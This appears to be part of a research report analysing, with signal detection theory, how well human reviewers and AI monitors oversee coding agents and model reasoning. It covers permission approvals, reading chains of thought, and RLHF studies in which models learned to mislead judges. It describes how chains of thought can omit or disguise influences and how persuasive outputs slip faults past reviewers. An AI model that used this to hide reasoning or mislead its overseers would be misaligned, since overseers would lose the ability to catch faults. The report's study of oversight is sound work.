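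Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing human reviewers with auto mode. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, even when approved. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The rest of the table is calculated from the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which Anthropic also reports.

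| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%, which is only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. If the testers had done as well on the 116 commands that auto mode allowed as they did overall, they would have caught about 16, but they caught six. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too, which limits how much a second check of this kind can add.

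The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This drop is large, but even the early rate is very low, so most of the problem was present before a tester had worked through a long series of requests. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length.

### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so d′ and c can't be calculated. Reviewers with very different sensitivity and response bias could have the same 13.6% hit rate.

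| Assumed false-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If testers refused only 1% of harmless commands, they had some ability to recognise danger but rarely acted on it. If they refused 10%, their refusals were nearly random. In every case c is high, because a group that accepts most dangerous commands and most harmless ones is by definition reluctant to flag. A high c doesn't show that the testers weighed the evidence and found it too weak, since someone who clicks "approve" without reading would get the same score.

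The decline over a session has the same ambiguity. Suppose the testers refused 3% of harmless commands early on. If they later lost sensitivity but kept the same criterion, they would have refused about 12%. If they kept the same sensitivity but adopted a stricter criterion for refusing, they would have refused about 0.5%. If they only read about 30% as many requests, they would have refused about 0.9%. The sessions also contained ordinary requests, so counting the refusals among those could probably rule out some of these explanations.

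Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the testers didn't read the planted commands, since anyone who did should have easily recognised the danger. But some testers may have read the command and decided that it couldn't matter in a test environment. They might have been right to demand more evidence of danger there than on a computer holding their own work. A laboratory setting doesn't always make people careless, though. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues studied missed fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic.

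Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people and doesn't track anyone's attention over time. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more requests, which would put more careless people in the late group even if nobody's attention had declined. The mammography researchers checked for a similar problem by repeating their analysis on sessions of at least a given length, and the pattern remained. Anthropic's article describes no such check and doesn't give the number of testers in the early and late groups. Dangerous commands were also very rare, with only one planted per person, so some of the misses may come from the prevalence effect.

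The testers' expertise is also unclear. The article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced in Willison (2026), a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Their expertise matters because a person who can't read shell commands has low sensitivity however carefully they review them.

The experiment also leaves out auto mode's false alarms. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since people get work done with it, but its 89% and the testers' 13.6% are hit rates at unknown points on two ROC curves. A false alarm is also less disruptive in auto mode, because the agent can often find another way to do the task without interrupting anyone. That justifies a lower threshold for blocking, which could explain some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points when the commands were clearly dangerous.

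Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the result when it made auto mode the default. Willison, an independent software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but notes that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The result is strong evidence that approval requests protected these testers very poorly, but much weaker evidence about how well an attentive developer could review the same commands.

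### Approvals in ordinary use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August article, up from 93% in its March article. The increase could mean that people became less attentive, that the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or that the mix of users and requests changed. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate is consistent with both careful and careless reviewing.

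Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they clearly don't approve everything out of habit. A plan appears before the work begins so that the user can judge the agent's approach, whereas a request to run one command often interrupts work already under way. But people also reject plans because they want something different or have changed their minds, so a rejection is weak evidence that they can detect a dangerous step. Plans may also need correction more often than commands do. The difference between the 39% and 3% rejection rates therefore can't show how much less attention people pay to commands.

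Many users have also reduced the number of requests they receive. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. Commands that run this way get no human review, so the 97% approval rate excludes them.

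Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This result agrees with the tester study's and avoids that study's artificial setting. However, users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

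### How agent design can wear reviewers down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of current agents makes such failures likely, a position they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is correct, safe and part of the task. Most requests are routine, so people learn to answer them quickly and then find it hard to switch to careful analysis for the one request that needs it. Over a longer period, people who leave their work to an agent may lose the knowledge they need to check it.

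Mitchell and colleagues build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In signal detection terms, people who approve quickly from habit read less, while loss of expertise lowers sensitivity even for outputs that people read, and rest would not restore that expertise. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training agents on people's hurried approvals could reward outputs that are easy to accept.

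Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often as one step in a longer plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Their position paper doesn't measure how much a reviewer's d′ declines after months of supervising agents, and some of the evidence it cites concerns people using AI for other tasks, such as writing essays.

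Its suggestions include enforced breaks and checks on whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as often. The mammography results complicate both suggestions. Those experts read about 25% faster by the end of a long session without detecting fewer cancers, so a shorter review time alone doesn't prove that review has become worse. After a break, they recalled more healthy women but did not find significantly more cancers. Breaks could still help people whose sensitivity has declined, but organisations would need to measure both hits and false alarms to know whether they do.

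Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer see how the changes fit together. Irreversible actions would still need approval before they are taken.

### More output than anyone can read

Fewer interruptions don't reduce how much an agent produces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

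Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, estimates how long a person would take to read one week of agent output in each department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The last figure exceeds the 168 hours in a week. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so 424 hours is more than six million words. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would cover about 2% of them.

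Nobody needs to read all of this output, since much of it may be routine and automated tests can check some of the code. But 250 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and checking code for mistakes usually takes longer. The figures describe one unusually heavy user of AI, but they show that a person can be nominally responsible for far more of an agent's output than they could read. If the engineer read 2% of the output chosen at random, the hit rate couldn't exceed 2% on average, however skilled the engineer was, and a higher rate would depend on knowing which parts to check.

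More material makes detection harder even for someone who has time to read it all, because each extra sound entry is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a reviewer flags a faulty log entry 90% of the time and a sound one 0.5% of the time. With 20 sound entries, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%. With 200, it is 63%. To keep it at 10% in the longer log, the reviewer has to apply a stricter cut-off to each entry, which lowers the chance of flagging a faulty one from 90% to about 71%. In a log of 2,000 entries, the chance of flagging a faulty one falls to about 49%. A longer log is therefore worse evidence, even when the reviewer is neither tired nor careless and is just as good at telling a faulty entry from a sound one.

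Several agents working at once add pressure to answer quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. Extra checking therefore delays work, which makes careful reading seem less worthwhile even when the possible harm is the same. Reviewers also get little help from the requests in deciding what to read first, because trivial and serious ones can sound equally urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compares the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box with as much alarm as they would show over a bleeding finger.

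Shorter records might help if they kept the entries that matter. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of giving people enough detail about an agent's reasoning and actions without overwhelming them, and reports three user studies on the problem. A summary that cuts 2,000 entries to 20 would spare the reviewer most of the false alarms in the example above. But if the summary leaves out the faulty entry, even a careful reader will miss the fault.

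## Missing or unreadable reasoning, and the judgement that nothing is wrong

Reviewers who flag an output can usually point to a reason, such as a suspicious path or a false claim, but when they accept one, they often have only the fact that they looked and found nothing. Mazor (2025) argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that a person who judges something to be absent relies on a belief about themselves, that they would have noticed it if it were there.

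Mazor gives the example of a shopper looking for a durian, a tropical fruit with a powerful smell. The shopper smells nothing, so they sniff a mandarin to check that their nose is working. If they can smell it, they can more safely conclude that the shop has no durians, because a working nose would have detected one, even though the mandarin itself is not evidence about what the shop sells. Similarly, a developer who sees no sign of trouble in an agent's log can conclude that the agent did nothing wrong only if trouble would have left a sign in the log and the developer would have spotted it.

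### Why absence is harder to judge than presence

In detection experiments, people say whether a faint pattern was present. They answer "absent" more slowly and less confidently than "present", even when "absent" is correct. Mazor notes that they often can't tell whether they missed a pattern or there was none.

Mazor explains this with the version of signal detection theory in which the two distributions have different widths. The visible strength of a pattern varies from trial to trial, so some patterns land far above the cut-off and leave no doubt. Trials without a pattern vary less, so few land far enough below the cut-off to be equally convincing.

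We can use one of Mazor's simulations to calculate how much this matters. The evidence has a mean of 0 when there is no pattern. When there is a pattern, the mean varies between trials, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Every trial also has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the evidence on one trial is 0.5. If a pattern would have been strong on that trial, with a mean of 4, this evidence is about 400 times as likely without a pattern as with one. If a pattern would have been weak, with a mean of 2, it is only 2.7 times as likely. Someone who doesn't know how strong a pattern would have been has to average over the possibilities, which makes the evidence about 6 times as likely without a pattern.

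When experimenters degrade the picture itself, people don't know from trial to trial how visible a pattern would have been. They therefore give seeing nothing the same modest weight on every trial, even though it should sometimes be nearly conclusive and sometimes count for very little. As a result, they are less sure when they judge a pattern absent, and their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

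The difference in confidence shrinks or reverses when experimenters disrupt people's attention instead of degrading the picture. Mazor suggests that people can sense a lapse in their own attention but not a loss of information before it reached them. They can therefore rightly treat seeing nothing as strong evidence that nothing was there when they were paying attention, and discount it when they weren't. If they overestimate how much attention matters, they will adjust too far, which could explain the reversals.

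A reviewer's evidence can fail in both of these ways. Someone who skimmed half of a log during a phone call probably knows it and can go back, but someone who carefully reads a log with half its entries missing may get no such warning, and their care may even make them more confident. The experiments used faint patterns, so applying them to logs is an analogy.

People notice that something is missing more easily when they know exactly where it should be. Mazor points out that a missing J is obvious between I and K but hard to notice in a jumble of letters. Similarly, if an agent's log always lists a backup before a deletion, a reviewer can see the gap left by a skipped backup, whereas a free-form account of the agent's work would show no gap.

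People's beliefs about what they would notice can also be wrong. In experiments that Mazor describes, researchers led some people to believe that common words are more memorable than rare ones. In a later memory test, these people were more likely to judge common words as new, apparently because they thought they would have remembered them. A reviewer with too much faith in a log, or in their own reading of it, could similarly approve faulty work because they think they would have noticed a fault.

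### What a clean reading is worth

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent's work has a fault, reads the agent's account of the work, and finds nothing wrong. Let s be the probability that the reviewer would have found a fault if there were one. If sound work never looks suspicious, finding nothing wrong multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − s.

A 5% suspicion of a fault means odds of 1 to 19. If a fault would show in the text 90% of the time, and the reviewer never overlooks one that shows, finding nothing lowers the odds to 1 to 190 and the suspicion to about 0.5%. If a fault would show only 30% of the time, the same review, also finding nothing, lowers the suspicion only to 3.6%.

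That difference can change the decision. If accepting a fault is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the reviewer should flag whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2%. A clean reading then justifies accepting the work in the 90% case, but in the 30% case the reviewer should still hold it back or look for other evidence.

Reviewers also miss some of the faults that are visible in the text. If they notice only half of them, the suspicion falls only to 2.8% in the 90% case and 4.3% in the 30% case. More careful reading can lower these figures, but in the 30% case it can't bring the suspicion below 3.6%, because the other 70% of faults don't appear in the text. To go lower, the reviewer needs a different source, such as the files the agent changed.

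### Legibility and coverage

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a plan that the finished work would not. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. The paper accepts that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and warns that it may be fragile because developers' choices could make the text less informative.

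*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures, each scored from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

| Score | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gibberish, or not in the language of the prompt | None of the necessary steps |
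| 1 | Mostly unintelligible, with a few readable pieces | Just a few of the steps |
| 2 | Partly understandable, or in mixed languages | Some steps, with several important ones missing |
| 3 | Mostly understandable, with occasional difficult phrases | Most of the steps |
| 4 | Easy to follow throughout | All of the steps |

The legibility and coverage scores are independent. A complete derivation in Chinese answering an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, while a fluent paragraph that only restates the question gets 4 for legibility and 0 for coverage. Neither score penalises length or wrong turns, and a confused chain of reasoning can still be fully legible.

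Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) score chains of thought for legibility and coverage. They tested this scoring by damaging good chains of thought in known ways. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense cut the legibility score to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score but often left the legibility score high, so text can still read smoothly when a crucial step is missing.

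They then scored five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. A reviewer can't tell from these averages how the gaps are distributed across chains. Average coverage of 95.3% could mean that about one chain in five lacks a step or so, or that one in twenty is empty and the rest are complete.

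These scores also can't supply s in the calculation above, which is how often the text reveals a fault when the work is faulty, because Emmons and colleagues scored only chains that led to correct answers. They did this because a model that fails a hard question may write confused reasoning, and its score would then reflect its ability as well as its openness. They add that their test doesn't cover models that are trying to evade a monitor, or measure whether the text reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

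*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers often come with invalid written reasoning, especially on harder problems, even when the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. A reviewer who flags answers because of a bad step in the reasoning will therefore sometimes flag a correct one.

### What people find when they read the reasoning

Most tests of whether a chain of thought reveals a fault use an AI model as the reader. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes using one leading AI agent to monitor another as typical practice. Tests with human readers are rarer and cover quite different questions.

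*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a reviewer's task. The researchers recruited 800 online workers and showed each of them one case: a picture, a short description of a moral situation, an AI's verdict on it and the reasoning behind the verdict. They left the reasoning intact in some cases and, in others, removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Each worker then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

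The first column of figures in the table below comes from the study, and the other two are calculated from it. The last column shows how far an initial 5% probability of that kind of error falls when a reader raises no flag.

| Chain of thought | Readers who flagged an error | d′ | Suspicion after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% (false alarms) | | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 3.6% |
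| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 2.1% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 1.9% |

The readers didn't know what kind of chain they would get, so they can't have set a stricter cut-off for missing steps than for contradictions. The difference in hits must come from the evidence. Readers can find a contradiction on the page, but they can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there. When one of these readers found no error, the suspicion of a missing step fell only to 3.6%, the same as in the 30% case above.

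The wording of the question may exaggerate the gap, because some readers may have noticed a missing step without considering it a "factual or logical error". The figures also pool hundreds of people who made one judgement each, so they describe the group rather than any one reader. Moral questions are a hard test too, because readers can reasonably disagree about the verdict. But when Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task, the models also did much worse on missing steps than on contradictions or invented details. Missing steps were the most common kind of error in the unaltered reasoning of six models that handle both pictures and text, so the errors readers are worst at catching may be the ones they meet most often.

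Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced a later one. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for simple arithmetic problems. They counted a sentence as influential if deleting it changed the meaning of the later sentence when the model wrote it again. Then 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions, each time trying to pick the one influential sentence out of four.

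People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing (a d′ of only about 0.15), and nobody scored above 48%. Participants who spent longer on a question did no better, nor did those with a scientific background. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time, so agreement did not mean they were right, as with the radiologists who agreed more at lower doses.

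The result bears only indirectly on reviewing. In one of the questions, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to plan its next move instead of stating the length of a sprint. A reader trying to follow the calculation would sensibly have ignored that sentence. People can fail this test and still notice that a sum is wrong or that a plan involves deleting a database. The study is better evidence against a more ambitious use of the text, which is reading it to find out why the model did something.

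Accuracy also differed between the models, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3, which is worse than guessing. Each model had so few questions that the choice of questions could explain some of this gap. Still, the difference suggests that a result about one model's reasoning may not hold for another's.

Long reasoning can be hard to review even when every sentence is readable. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), nine experienced users who looked for errors in long chains of thought reported being overloaded. They had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself, branched off or jumped abruptly between steps. Some checked the initial plan, some the main assumptions, and some the passages where the model repeated itself, which they took as a sign of difficulty. With only nine participants, the study can show what kinds of trouble readers have but not how many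 errors they miss.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated how well they could follow each step of a text without confusion. DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning scored 3.46, explanations written afterwards scored 4.28, summaries scored 4.54, and step-by-step solutions known to be correct scored 4.84. The raw reasoning was also more tiring and frustrating to read.

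### Omissions in current models

Researchers can test for an omission in a chain of thought by changing one thing in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and comparing its answers with and without the change. If the answers differ, a reader of the chain of thought ought to be able to tell that the change affected them. Researchers test for other faults in other ways, such as giving the model a coding task that has no honest solution and checking whether the reader can tell that it cheated.

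OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a series of such tests on Astra, released in September 2026, with another AI model as the reader. The reader was generally worse at judging behaviour from Astra's chains of thought than from those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, which often left out or weakened the evidence the reader needed. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty chains. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

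Two other tests covered destructive actions and health questions in which a patient had expressed an opinion. In both, changing the input shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale" that hid the influence of the change. Such a chain could get full marks for both legibility and coverage, since it is readable and contains enough reasoning to reach the answer. The reader has no gap to notice, because another argument replaces the real influence.

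On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's opinion more often than Sol's, so they sometimes contained evidence that was missing from the chain of thought. Across the whole series, a reader who saw only actions and final outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but a reader who saw everything generally did worse with Astra. Seeing the reasoning still helped the reader considerably with both models.

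An empty chain of thought is easier to notice than a misleading one, but a reviewer can easily mistake it for a sign that nothing is wrong. Finding no fault in a full chain is evidence that the work is sound, but an empty chain gives the reviewer nothing to check. It might even make a fault more likely. If 20% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones came with an empty chain, seeing one would double the odds of a fault, and a reviewer who had put the chance of a fault at 5% should raise it to about 9.5%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones could vary a lot between models and tasks, particularly if an agent has something to gain from leaving no record.

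Part of the measured decline may also come from the reader's cut-off. OpenAI's score combines the reader's hit rate and correct-rejection rate. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six tests from the same series, describes one version of the score as the geometric mean of the two rates, so the square of that version is the product of the rates. If a reader's sensitivity (d′) stays at 2, moving the cut-off (c) from 0 to 1 lowers that product from 0.71 to 0.49, a fall of almost a third.

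OpenAI reports a case that fits this pattern. Among short chains from the impossible coding tasks, Astra still scored worse than Sol, mostly because of where the reader drew the line between cheating and honest work. Wording also contributed slightly, because Astra tended to describe a workaround as an ordinary way of organising code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

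Fuller reasoning can also cause false alarms. On longer chains from the same coding tasks, the reader wrongly suspected some of Sol's honest work because Sol had written about shortcuts that it tried and then reversed. Human reviewers may make the same mistake if they judge a model by ideas it abandoned.

### Whether the reasoning will stay informative

Emmons and colleagues tested their measures on hard questions because a model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning has to put the important steps in the text, where a reader can find them. On an easy problem, the model can reach the answer without the text, which may then be only a justification added afterwards.

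As models improve, more problems become easy in this sense. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, the model could still do far more than its predecessors, and tests by AISI suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer that setting to users, but the result matters for reviewers because it means Astra can do more of its work without leaving evidence in the text.

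OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this trend will continue, making more intelligent models harder to monitor through their reasoning. It relies on two indirect measures, which the researchers call imperfect: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes in its reasoning when instructed to. *The First Few Tokens Matter* gives a reason for caution about the second measure. Across 12 models, the relation between this control and how much a reader could learn from the reasoning depended on the kind of control and the test used.

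How well a model's written reasoning explains its inner workings is separate from how useful it is to a reviewer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied three models whose internals can be inspected. In a task on security flaws, they found relevant information inside the models and evidence that it influenced the output. Yet an AI reading the reasoning did no better than always giving the most common answer, even though it had the correct answer for reference. In a task where an authority's hint could sway the model, the AI reader could tell changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the models' internals found no compact mechanism behind the change.

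The hint task offers some reassurance after the poor results of Levy and colleagues' participants. A reviewer can spot a sign that something went wrong without knowing how the model reached its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) likewise notes that a chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. But if a reviewer finds nothing wrong in an unfaithful chain, that result is harder to interpret, because there is less reason to believe that a fault would have shown.

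Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline with extra training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one because training had compressed it, one because training had taught the model to obscure things from a monitor, and one because of documents in its training data. All three became easier to monitor. The extra training doesn't require a monitor, which avoids teaching the model to please a particular reader. They measured the improvement with automated methods, so human readers might benefit more or less, especially if the more informative reasoning is also longer.

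## Persuasive outputs that move judgement towards acceptance

A gap in an agent's reasoning leaves the reviewer with less evidence. A well-argued case for a wrong answer provides plenty of evidence, but it misleadingly favours acceptance. This slant shifts the evidence in one direction rather than making it more variable, as noise does. Its effect depends on whether it shifts the evidence only for faulty outputs or for sound ones too.

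The table starts from a reviewer who flags 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Noise widens both distributions by 42% | 72% | 28% | 1.18 | 0 |
| Faulty outputs look half a standard deviation better | 63% | 20% | 1.18 | 0.25 |
| All outputs look half a standard deviation better | 63% | 9% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
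| Reviewer raises the cut-off by half a standard deviation | 63% | 9% | 1.68 | 0.5 |

Persuasive presentation that favours only faulty outputs makes them look more like sound ones, which lowers d′, the measure of how well reviewers tell the two apart. A confident tone or tidy formatting that makes every output look better leaves d′ unchanged, but reviewers reject less of both the faulty and the sound work. If faults are rare, this can raise the share of correct decisions while letting more faults through. With 50 faulty outputs in 1,000, for example, that share can rise from 80% to 90% while reviewers miss about eight more faults.

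A reviewer who knows the size of a general slant can cancel it by lowering the cut-off by the same amount. That doesn't work when the slant favours only faulty outputs, because lowering the cut-off enough to restore an 80% hit rate would also raise the false-alarm rate from 20% to 37%.

### Moved evidence or a moved criterion

The last two rows of the table are identical, so you can't tell from hits and false alarms whether the outputs have become more persuasive or the reviewer has become more reluctant to flag. Asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers doesn't help, because moving every output half a standard deviation one way has the same effect as moving every rating boundary half a standard deviation the other way.

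An experimenter can separate the two explanations by mixing plain outputs in with the polished ones. If the reviewer has become more reluctant to flag anything, hits and false alarms will fall to 63% and 9% on the plain outputs too. If polishing has only made the polished outputs seem more acceptable, the rates on the plain ones will stay at 80% and 20%. The outputs have to be unlabelled and in random order so that the reviewer can't prepare a different standard for each kind. Even then, a reviewer who recognises the polished style might judge it more leniently.

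A second check removes the cut-off by asking the reviewer to compare two equally faulty outputs, one plain and one polished, and say which looks more suspicious. The reviewer will pick the plain one half the time if polish makes no difference, and about 64% of the time if polish makes an output look half a standard deviation better. This test also has a weakness, because some people may pick the plainer output whenever they are unsure.

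The answer matters for choosing a remedy, because slanted evidence can still mislead a reviewer who follows every instruction about when to flag.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and the developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The language model can raise its score by giving more correct answers or by making its answers more convincing, whether or not they are correct.

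An example shows how much the second route could reduce the share of wrong answers that reviewers flag. A model can give four different wrong answers to a question, and a reviewer would flag each one 80% of the time. If the model always gives the answer that this reviewer finds least suspicious, the reviewer flags it only when they would have flagged all four. If the four judgements are independent, that happens 0.8⁴ of the time, or 41%. The reviewer is as skilled as before, and the model need not intend to deceive.

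In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Its judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Another model wrote programs. Its judges were ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, so a general change in the judges' criterion can't easily explain a difference between the two.

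For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The "general" one learned from public votes on chatbot replies, and the "task-specific" one from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. This report uses "miss" for a wrong output that a person accepts, which the paper calls a false positive.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted (misses) | Judgements that were wrong | Change in approval |
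|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Questions, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The miss rates are comparable because they cover only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports a change in correctness of −1.8 points for the general reward.

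These figures also show roughly what happened to false alarms. Approvals consist of sound outputs accepted plus faulty outputs accepted, and errors consist of sound outputs rejected plus faulty outputs accepted. It follows that

change in sound outputs rejected = ½ (change in errors − change in approvals + change in correctness)

with every term a share of all outputs. For the general reward, this gives a fall of about 2 points, while faulty outputs accepted rose by about 9. If correctness didn't change in the other two cases, sound outputs rejected rose by about 5 points with the task-specific reward and stayed level for programs. A stricter criterion, or a slant that favoured all outputs equally, should have reduced false alarms by nearly as much as hits. The pattern is closer to a slant that favours faulty outputs, so the judges lost sensitivity.

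With the task-specific reward, people were wrong 58.5% of the time after training. If right and wrong answers were about equally common, they would have done better by guessing at random. Misleading evidence can push a judge's accuracy below chance, while noise can only reduce it to chance.

The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on questions answered by either model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). The trained model had become better at arguing for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing.

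In the programming task, training removed the faults that reviewers usually check for but left others in place. Judges in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. After training, wrong programs often passed the tests that judges wrote themselves. One passed all four of a judge's tests, and the judge was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

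### Whether ordinary training has this effect

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an unintended consequence of a standard training method. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the reward model was given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether an argument was true. The language model was given only the beginning of each passage, which was too little to determine the right answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

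Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward, using a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it went from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to guessing. However, the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate, so the original result seems to depend on more than the missing text. In the programming task, length limits cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and may also have encouraged denser programs that people found harder to read.

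According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna's team answers that those judges had other aids and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

This is a strong objection to treating the experiment as a typical case of RLHF, but a much weaker one to its finding about people, because the human judges did have the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how judges would have done with their corrected model. A model that is right 72% of the time would give judges fewer wrong answers to accept, but those wrong answers might still be persuasive.

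A control experiment by Wen and colleagues is consistent with the critique. When they rewarded the model for actual correctness, it was correct more often and misled people far less often. On the questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, and judges tended to say they were unsure. Training is therefore most likely to produce slant where a wrong answer that seems right earns the same reward as a right one.

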